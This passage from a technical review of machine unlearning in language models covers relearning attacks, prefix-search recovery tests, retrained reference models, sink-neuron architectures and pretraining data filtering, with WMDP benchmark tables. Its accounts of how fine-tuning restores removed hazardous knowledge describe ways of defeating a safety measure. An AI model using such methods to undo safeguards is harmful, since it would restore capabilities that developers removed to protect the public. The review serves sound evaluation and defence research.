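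They raise a similar objection to tests that search for a prompt prefix that makes the model answer again. A prefix of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits. They estimate that specifying the right options for 55% of WMDP's biology questions takes about 1,430 bits, so in principle the prefix could contain the answers. The 1,500 bits are an upper limit, and a search that uses fewer than ten questions is unlikely to come near it.

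Their experiment is more persuasive. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on the biology test questions until it had memorized them, then used seven questions to find a prefix that worked well on that copy. Adding the prefix before questions to the original model raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The original model had not undergone unlearning, so the rise could not have been a recovery of removed knowledge. The prefix may have carried some answers, or it may just have made the model better at multiple choice.

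Measured recovery also depends on the scoring method. Feng and colleagues found that unlearned models regained most of their accuracy after retraining when scored by the probabilities of the answer letters A to D. Models unlearned with NPO recovered much less when scored by the probabilities of the answers' wording. A verifier who used only letters might conclude that a model had regained facts it still couldn't state. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting recovery in several formats, along with an estimate of how much information the test could have added.

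### Sentence form and topic

The choice of retraining data also affects how much removed knowledge returns. In BLUR, an earlier benchmark, models recovered more when the retraining text was closer in topic to the forgotten subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that this comparison was flawed because BLUR used a fixed number of passes over datasets of different sizes, so the model took more training steps on the larger ones.

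Most of the advantage of related text disappeared when every dataset was given the same number of training steps and compared by its best score along the way. In a test on Harry Potter, the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much as descriptions of the characters did. But the score measured overlap in wording with the original model's answers, so a damaged model would also have scored higher if it merely started writing normal sentences again.

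Their controlled experiment avoids this problem. They took a Llama-2-7B model that had learned the TOFU authors and unlearned ten of them. The test questions gave an author's birthplace and birth date and asked for the full name, and only the exact name counted as recovery. They retrained the model on one of two datasets:

- **Same topic:** other questions about the same authors, such as where one of them was born.
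- **Same form:** questions that ask for a full name in the same way, but about different authors.

They measured how alike two sentences are by

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one into the other ÷ length of the longer one).

The same-form data had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the same-topic data. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the same-topic data brought back none of the names, even though that data contains them. Training on the same-form data, which never mentions the authors, restored names within a few steps. One restored name was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which no model could plausibly produce from a birthplace and a date, so the unlearned model must have kept it.

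These names returned even though, like the random birthdays, they came from fine-tuning. The unlearning, retraining and test questions all had the same form in this experiment, whereas Deeb and Roger unlearned the birthdays as sentences and retrained the model with multiple choice. The two experiments also used different models and differed in how long the unlearning lasted. Fine-tuned facts may therefore be easier to remove, but still not easy in every setting.

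A verifier who retrains the model on data in only one form could miss knowledge that another form would bring back. Feng and colleagues found that recovery tended to take fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. Yoon and colleagues recommend that developers rewrite the forget set in varied sentence forms before unlearning, and report that this makes forgotten answers less likely to return.

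### Low recovery in damaged models

If nothing returns after retraining, the knowledge may be gone, or the model may be too damaged to answer anything. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) gave 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same short retraining on 50 documents from the forget set, then tested them on WMDP's 3,260 biology and computer-security questions. Fifty documents are unlikely to contain the answers to more than a small share of these questions, so most of any large rise in accuracy should come from knowledge the model had kept.

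The table shows accuracy after unlearning and again after retraining. Adaptive RMU is a variant of RMU. The Align-then-Unlearn (ATU) method had almost no effect here.

| Method | Hazardous security questions | Ordinary security questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.2% | 75.0% | 65.7% |
| RMU | 25.9% → 44.1% | 50.0% → 75.0% | 64.7% → 64.6% |
| Adaptive RMU | 25.6% → 44.2% | 30.0% → 75.0% | 61.4% → 64.6% |
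| NPO | 27.6% → 42.9% | 55.0% → 75.0% | 62.9% → 64.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.6% → 26.6% | 40.0% → 40.0% | 26.8% → 28.7% |
| ATU | 44.1% → 44.0% | 75.0% → 75.0% | 65.7% → 66.5% |

The change in the first column is a misleading measure of resistance to relearning for gradient ascent and ATU, the two methods that rank best on it. ATU had removed nothing, so there was nothing to recover. Gradient ascent had left a model that could do little but guess on any subject, and the short retraining was not enough to repair it. In the same test on Zephyr-7B, another open-weight model, gradient ascent had also reduced general knowledge to the level of guessing, but accuracy on the hazardous questions rose by 17 points after retraining, so even a collapsed model may still hold the knowledge.

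Five methods lowered the Llama model's scores on the hazardous questions without severely damaging its general knowledge: the first three in the table, SimNPO, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With each of the five, the model regained about 95% or more of the accuracy it had lost, averaged over biology and security.

Retraining also restored knowledge that unlearning was not meant to remove. Adaptive RMU had cut accuracy on ordinary security questions from 75% to 30%, and retraining brought it back to 75%. The question set is probably very small, since every score is a multiple of 5%, but the other methods show the same pattern. A model that regains its general understanding of computer security can rule out more wrong options on the hazardous questions, even if some of the targeted facts are gone. When both scores rise together,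 part of the apparent recovery of hazardous knowledge may therefore come from this general understanding. Open-ended questions about names, dates or numbers would help show whether the targeted facts themselves returned, because general competence doesn't supply those answers.

Ataee and Triantafillou propose a way to detect a collapse before retraining. For each weight, they average the squared gradient of the loss over a set of texts, which shows how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. They calculate how much these values changed during unlearning. With RMU, the change was 7% on the forget texts and 0.2% on general text. With gradient ascent, it was 4% and 15%, a sign that the damage extended far beyond the targeted knowledge.

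They also report that models with a larger change on the forget texts recovered more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across the 11 versions. This only weakly supports using the measure to predict recovery, because three of the 11 had hardly changed and so had nothing to recover. Also, among the five methods that worked without a collapse, DPO caused the largest change, but the DPO model recovered the fewest points because the method had removed the least.

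### Methods designed to resist relearning

Newer methods aim to make recovery harder. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, propose JensUn, which trains the model to answer "No idea" to the forget questions. Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions P and the target Q:

JSD = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½ · (P + Q).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this loss is bounded above and below. Its gradient also starts small. If the model initially gives the target token a probability of 0.01, the gradient on the token scores has a total size of 0.05, compared with 1.98 for ordinary refusal training. Singh and colleagues use the same kind of loss to keep the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original's. They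 argue that the balance between the two losses allows longer training with less damage.

The test of JensUn used 100 questions about five lesser-known historical subjects, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. Each question appeared in 15 wordings, with and without other questions and their answers in the prompt, and a fact counted as forgotten only if the model never gave the right answer. By this count, Llama-3.2-3B knew 76% of the facts before unlearning. The table shows the share it knew after unlearning and after two kinds of retraining.

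| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated data | After the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

At the default 200 steps, JensUn was no better than RMU at keeping removed knowledge from returning after training on the retain set. Doubling the number of steps made JensUn better than RMU, whose own results changed by only about a point. An automated judge rated the JensUn model's answers about as good as the original model's, so a general collapse doesn't explain why so little of the removed knowledge returned.

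Singh and colleagues retrained the JensUn model on the forget questions from two subjects and tested it on the other three. It correctly answered three of the 60 held-out questions (5%) after 200 retraining steps and nine (15%) after 1,000. Some of the removed knowledge may therefore have survived, but the model also had up to 30 attempts at each question, so once it stopped refusing, it could have guessed some answers. Without a comparison model that never learned the facts, it is hard to say how many of the nine were lucky guesses.

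The test could also miss knowledge that the model still has. Deeb and Roger warn that held-out retraining may fail if a model suppresses each fact separately, and a model might similarly keep refusing questions about Salem after it has started answering questions about the Cod Wars. Singh and colleagues partly address this by retraining on 2, 5 or 10 of the 20 Salem questions, which brought back at most one of the others. But they used at most ten examples, while Deeb and Roger used 628.

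In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for why retraining so often restores removed knowledge. They recorded a Llama model's activations on forget texts and used principal component analysis to show that a few dominant directions account for most of the variation. Unlearning by gradient ascent changed the activations mainly along these directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Retraining reversed much less of the change along the minor directions.

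In a simplified model of training, they derive

share recovered ≈ 1 − e^(−c · σ² · T),

where σ² is the variation along a direction, T the number of retraining steps and c a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variation of another, then by the time retraining has recovered 99% of the change along the first, it has recovered only about 5% along the second.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the forget loss, so the training acts mostly on the minor ones. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's design, which retrains the model on 80% of the removed facts and checks it on the other 20%. In the table, the base method pushes the activations in part of each layer away from their original direction. CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), an earlier technique by other researchers, removes dominant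 directions from the gradients instead.

| Method | WMDP security | WMDP biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Base method | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| Base + MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| Base + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| Base + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

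MCU alone lowered accuracy after retraining by only 1 to 4 points. CIR accounted for most of the reduction, and adding MCU to it lowered accuracy by another 3 to 9 points. With both, the model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its MMLU accuracy stayed within 1.3 points of the original model's 65.1%.

These facts come from pretraining, and all three sets build on sets that Deeb and Roger made. Their 88% recovery rate therefore describes the methods they tried and isn't a fixed limit on unlearning. But low recovery from one retraining procedure does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger tested a method meant to make models resist fine-tuning, and its protection failed once they tried a wider range of learning rates and training lengths. The formula above also predicts that changes along the minor directions would reverse with enough steps, although Xiao and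 colleagues argue that the retraining gradients along those directions largely cancel out.

### Exposure counts and recovery

All these experiments used Llama, Phi, Zephyr, Gemma or Qwen models, whose developers have not released the full pretraining data, so the results can't show whether a fact a model saw a thousand times returns more easily than one it saw ten times. Deeb and Roger compared facts learned in pretraining with facts learned in fine-tuning, but the two groups differ in age, wording and connections to other facts as well as in exposure.

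Hubble would allow a direct test. A researcher could take the biographies planted 16, 64 and 256 times, unlearn part of each group until accuracy fell to the same level, retrain the model on four fifths of the removed biographies and test it on the rest. Retraining would also teach the biographies' shared template, so the standard twin, which never saw them, should get the same retraining as a control. If recovery of the held-out biographies still rose with the number of copies after accounting for the control, that would suggest that repetition makes knowledge harder to remove as well as easier to learn.

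OLMo would allow a similar test on real facts, using counts of how often each fact appears in its training corpus. The researcher would have to reduce the model's accuracy on frequent and rare facts to the same level, and exclude facts that the model can infer from one another. Otherwise, frequent facts might seem to return more often only because the model has more ways to infer them.

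## Comparison with a model that never saw the text

Several of the relearning experiments lacked a model that had never learned the removed facts, which made their results hard to interpret. Simpler tests are also hard to interpret without one. If an unlearned model answers 40% of the forget set correctly, the method may have removed too little, too much or the right amount, depending on how a model retrained without that set would score. A retrained model often scores well above zero, because it can learn a fact from other documents or infer it.

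### Three facts from one page

Suppose the page about Henrik Aldersund states three facts. His first research boat was called *Teist*, which no other document in the corpus mentions. He won a prize in 2011, which two other articles also report. His native language is Norwegian, which a model could guess from his name. The developer trains the model to unlearn the page and, for comparison, trains a second model from scratch without it.

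To measure how well a model knows such facts, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, use a truth ratio:

TR = P(right answer | question)^(1/length) ÷ average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length)

This is roughly TOFU's ratio turned upside down, so here a high value means that the model favours the right answer. They count a fact as recalled if the ratio is above 1. If a model gives "Teist" a probability of 0.60 and the wrong names an average of 0.02, the ratio is 30. The three facts might produce these ratios:

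| Fact | Original model | Retrained model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the boat (one article) | 30 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Year of the prize (three articles) | 14 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Native language (guessable) | 90 | 80 | 0.2 |

Judged against the retrained model, the unlearning is correct only for the boat. The method also removed the year of the prize, which two documents outside the forget set supply, and a guess that needs no document. A verifier who only required every ratio to be below 1 would still pass the unlearned model on all three facts. If Aldersund wanted the prize forgotten too, the forget set would have to contain all three articles, and the developer would have to train the comparison model without any of them.

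### Reciting text that the developer deleted

A retrained model may also recite some of the deleted text. Liu and colleagues deleted every exact copy of their memorized sequences, but their retrained models could still complete up to 40% of them. This share changed little between 350 million and 2.8 billion parameters. For the retrained version of OLMo-2-1B in *Train Once, Answer All*, the share was 74.4%. Ordinary variation explains some of the remaining 25.6%, since even the unmodified OLMo model recited fewer of these sequences at other checkpoints than at the one the researchers used to select them.

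An unlearning method that stops all such recitation removes more than deleting the exact copies would. A publisher may want that, but the resulting model does not match the retrained model.

These results also weaken exact matching as proof of membership. A common definition counts a text as part of the training data if it shares at least one run of n tokens with that data. Setting n to 50 misses near-copies that are enough for a model to learn the text, while setting it to 5 includes texts that share only an ordinary phrase with the corpus. Liu and colleagues list several thresholds that developers have used to look for test questions in their training data, including 50 characters for GPT-4 and eight tokens for Llama 3. They conclude that a single workable n is hard to find.

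A model's ability to complete a passage therefore doesn't prove that the exact passage was in the corpus. A search that finds no match proves little either. In one of the fine-tuning tests with altered copies, Liu and colleagues only switched letters at random between upper and lower case. This changes most of the tokens, but the models could often still reproduce the original. A developer could train on a disguised version of the text and truthfully report that a search found no exact match.

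To find sequences that a model can complete without training on a particular source, researchers gave the same prompts to models trained on other documents. These models could complete a larger share of the surviving sequences when the deletion was stricter. A verifier can run the same check before unlearning. If an unrelated model also completes a passage, the passage either follows a predictable pattern or is so common that both corpora contain it.

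### Reserving neurons for each source

Training a new model for every request is too expensive, so Ghosal and colleagues built the possibility of removal into the model before training. They call the result a natively unlearnable language model, or NULL. It changes only the fully connected layers, which hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Each of these layers computes a long list of intermediate values, called neurons, and the design works as follows:

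1. Divide the neurons in each layer into 500 shared neurons and 8,000 "sinks".
2. Use the title of each article as the seed of a random-number generator, which picks 100 sinks for that article.
3. During training on the article, switch on the shared neurons and those 100 sinks, and switch off the other 7,900.
4. To unlearn the article, stop switching on its combination of sinks.

A model with a billion parameters was trained this way on Wikipedia, with each of about 6 million articles treated as a separate source. Training made seven passes over the articles, for a total of about 32 billion tokens. Because the generator picks each article's 100 sinks at random, two articles share only one or two sinks on average, even if they cover the same subject.

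Nobody has to label which facts belong to which article. When the model trains on Aldersund's article, the shared neurons and the article's sinks both start to learn the name of his boat. Training on every other article partly erases what the shared neurons learned, but only one article in 80 uses any given sink, so the sinks learn the name first. Once the model predicts the name correctly, little error remains to correct, and any trace in the shared neurons fades. A fact that appears in many articles keeps being reinforced in the shared neurons instead, because they are active for every article.

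The idea comes from *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025), in which each repeated passage had its own sinks. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen passages, so some memorization remained elsewhere.

In a stricter version of the separation, repeated passages could change only the reserved neurons, and all other text could change only the remaining ones. That model learned more slowly. Removing the reserved neurons also made it worse at ordinary text, because the other neurons had adapted to their presence.

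### Results on unique, inferred and shared facts

To test the Wikipedia model, Ghosal and colleagues collected factual sentences that name at least two people, places or other entities. GPT-5 turned each sentence into a fill-in-the-blank question with plausible wrong answers. They then sorted the facts into three groups:

- **Shared facts** appear in more than one article.
- **Unique facts** appear in one article, and the retrained model gets them wrong (a truth ratio below 1).
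- **Inferred facts** also appear in one article, but the retrained model gets them right.

In the unlearned condition, the model ran with the sinks of the most similar other article switched on instead of the target article's own. The average truth ratio then fell sharply for unique facts and barely changed for inferred and shared ones. In all three groups, it ended close to the retrained model's average. The chart of these averages gives no exact values, so the remaining differences are hard to quantify.

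Part of this agreement follows from the definitions, because facts count as unique based on the retrained model's answers. That model was therefore bound to score low on the unique facts and high on the inferred ones. The NULL model divided the facts in much the same way, and this is the real evidence. A second retrained model with a different random seed would show how far two models that never saw an article differ by chance. Some of the inferred facts may also appear in other articles, in wording that the sorting software failed to match.

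For comparison, the researchers applied gradient ascent and NPO to a target article for up to five passes. Both methods lowered the truth ratio for facts in similar articles about as fast as for facts in the target. As described, this training used only the target article, so a retain set of similar articles might have protected some of the shared facts.

### Relearning the Harry Potter books

In a second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues removed a whole subject. They trained another model of the same size on 3.8 billion tokens from the seven Harry Potter books and C4, a collection of web pages. They grouped the web pages into 5,000 clusters by topic, gave each cluster its own sinks, and treated the books as one more cluster. They trained the comparison model on the web pages alone.

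With the books' sinks turned off, the model matched the comparison model's loss on the books' text and its truth ratio on 200 questions. Prompted with the first sentence of the series, which mentions the Dursleys and Privet Drive, the model continued with a report of a city council meeting. With the sinks on, its continuation mentioned Hogwarts and Dudley.

They also searched for the shortest prompts that would make the model recite text from the books, and divided the length of each recited text by the length of its prompt. A high ratio means the model supplies much of the text itself. The NULL model's ratios were again close to those of the comparison model.

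In the relearning test, each model was fine-tuned on part of the books and its loss was measured on other parts. An ordinary model unlearned with NPO lost the effect of unlearning in fewer than ten steps. The NULL model improved at about the same rate as the model that had never seen the books. That model improved because the chapters share characters, places and style, so a falling loss alone would not have shown that a model had retained anything from the books. NPO was the only unlearning method in this comparison, so the result doesn't show how the newer methods designed to resist relearning would perform.

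### What the design costs

The design did not noticeably reduce general ability. The NULL model averaged 56.0% across four benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. But both models are small, and Ghosal and colleagues have not tested the design on substantially larger ones.

The main drawback is that the developer has to define the sources before training. If each website is a source and three other sites have copied Aldersund's page, switching off the original site leaves the copies. The shared neurons may also have learned his home town from the repetition. A developer who defined sources by publisher could not remove a single article without removing everything else from that publisher. Ghosal and colleagues describe requests that don't match a predefined source as an open problem.

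The number of sinks also limits what the model learns. In tests on a quarter of Wikipedia, raising it from 50 to 250 per article increased the average truth ratio from about 1 to 5.8, so a model with too few sinks barely learns the facts. When in use, the model switches on the sinks for the source whose text most resembles the prompt, so a question that draws on two sources gets the sinks of only one.

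Switching off an article's sinks leaves the weights unchanged. That can work for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but anyone with a copy of the weights and the list of titles could switch the sinks back on. The developer could instead set the weights of those sinks to zero, but each sink is shared by about 75,000 of the 6 million articles. Deleting one article this way would remove only about 1% of every other article's sinks, but 55 deletions would remove about half of all the sinks. The comparisons with retraining covered switching sinks off, but not repeated permanent deletion.

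The design can't help with OLMo, Pythia or any other model already trained in the ordinary way, because these models have no sinks. Adding them would mean retraining from scratch, which unlearning is supposed to avoid.

Finding the right neurons after ordinary training is also difficult. In earlier work, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on 100 children's stories, each repeated 128 times, and then tried to remove the neurons that stored them. Removing the stories damaged the model more than removing memorized strings of random tokens did. They conclude that the model had stored the stories in the same neurons it used for language in general.

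### Models trained on filtered data

Developers can also leave a subject out of the training data, which produces a model that has hardly seen it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the data, and for the others they filtered out documents on biological topics with potential for misuse. Their most thorough filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another version, a classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless, using less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

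One study compared models trained on filtered data with copies of the unfiltered model that had undergone circuit breaking, a method that redirects the activations for forget texts. Before any further training, the two approaches worked about equally well. After fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken models quickly regained knowledge of the forget texts, a sign that the method had only suppressed it. The filtered models did not gain this knowledge.

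The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the circuit-broken models. Rathi and Radford (2026) report a similar factor for a harmless subject in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They filtered medical text out of the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and found these models ten times as robust to fine-tuning as models treated with a leading unlearning method.

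Multiple-choice scores can also mislead. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option would score 46% on their original test, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. Their models trained on filtered data could also answer questions about the subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A verifier shouldn't count that as a failure to forget, because a retrained model could also answer from the passage.

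A filtered model is only an approximate substitute for a retrained one. The word list also removed harmless documents, so the filtered models may lack background knowledge that a model retrained on everything except a narrower forget set would have, and they might learn the subject more slowly as a result. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) uses two filters to remove biology from Wikipedia. The weak filter drops only biology articles, and the strict one also drops medicine, chemistry and earth science. An unlearned model might pass against one of the resulting models and fail against the other.

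### A reference for relearning speed

A control model that never saw the forget set can also supply the baseline that Deeb and Roger found missing from measures of relearning speed. The verifier plots both models' scores after each step of the same further training:

excess at step t = unlearned model's score at t − retrained model's score at t

If the unlearned model reaches 80% accuracy after 30 training steps and the retrained model takes 300, the unlearned model probably retained some information from the text. But if the retrained model takes only 35, the unlearned model's fast relearning is not evidence that it retained anything.

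*UNO* (2025) made this comparison with models that generate images. After retraining, every unlearned model produced fewer images of the forgotten class than the model that had never seen it when the data were handwritten digits, and more when they were photographs of faces. This suggests that the digit models had become unusually resistant to relearning, while the face models had probably kept some of the removed information. A verifier could not have told this without the reference model. The test was a single run of 50 steps, so small differences could be due to chance.

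A model that was never trained on a subject can still learn it quickly once training on it begins. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models without the part of the training signal that teaches a player to respond to check. When they restored that signal, the models learned the skill with less than 1% of the data that an untrained model needed, or 3 to 7.5% counting a short warm-up. A 7-billion-parameter model also quickly learned a programming language that they had withheld from its earlier training.

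The chess models had learned most of what they needed for responding to check from the rest of their training. When Marosi and Antal replaced the correct responses with an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty, the same models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn it. Likewise, a model's general knowledge should help little with an arbitrary fact such as the name of Aldersund's boat. Fast relearning of such a fact is therefore better evidence that a trace survived than fast relearning of a skill or a broad subject, and held-out recovery is stronger evidence than either.

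The withheld skills also took less training to learn as the models' general ability improved. The reference therefore has to be about as capable as the unlearned model. A smaller or less trained reference would learn more slowly, and the verifier might mistake the unlearned model's greater general ability for knowledge that survived unlearning.

The fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million tokens, only about 0.06% of the amount used to train the models. Marosi and Antal note that the medical models recovered fully with less than 0.2%. The subjects and models differ, but somewhat longer fine-tuning might have taught the filtered models much of what they lacked. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much in absolute terms.

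### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

A research group can use one retraining run for many experiments. *Train Once, Answer All* describes ten experiments conducted during a single training run of 210 billion tokens. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the training data. Ai2's unmodified OLMo-2-1B served as the comparison. A verifier could leave out several unrelated forget sets at once and use the resulting model as the reference for all of them.

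To check whether the experiments interfered with one another, the researchers continued training from an existing checkpoint for 100 steps and found little interference. They couldn't check the deletion experiment this way because the checkpoint had already been trained on the deleted text. The same limitation applies to imitating a retrained model by continuing to train an exposed one without the forget set.

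The run also planted news articles from the MUSE benchmark 1, 10 or 100 times, some of them split into paragraphs. *Train Once, Answer All* gives no results for these articles, but a researcher could use them to test unlearning on text that appeared a known number of times in pretraining.

Yoon and colleagues accept an earlier checkpoint as a substitute for a model that never saw the text, but that checkpoint is less capable than the finished model. If the text entered training late, the developer can get a fairer reference by resuming from the checkpoint and repeating the remaining training without the text, much as Banaei and colleagues did with OLMo 2's mid-training.

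Suitable models already exist for some subjects. Hubble's standard models were not trained on the planted texts, and O'Brien and colleagues offer their filtered and unfiltered models as a test-bed for unlearning. A verifier can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and compare the result with a filtered model of the same size.

Small models can help estimate what retraining would do to a large one. Marosi and Antal measured how much withholding part of the training signal delayed six skills in models of 60 million to a billion parameters. From this they predicted the delay in 7-billion-parameter models with an average error of 0.058 nats, their unit of loss. They tested skills and groups of facts, such as the capitals of countries, so the method may not work for a single page.

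Training a new model to imitate an unlearned one takes a lot of computing power. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), the new model started from random weights and trained for as many steps as the original. A developer with that much computing power could instead retrain the model without the forget set.
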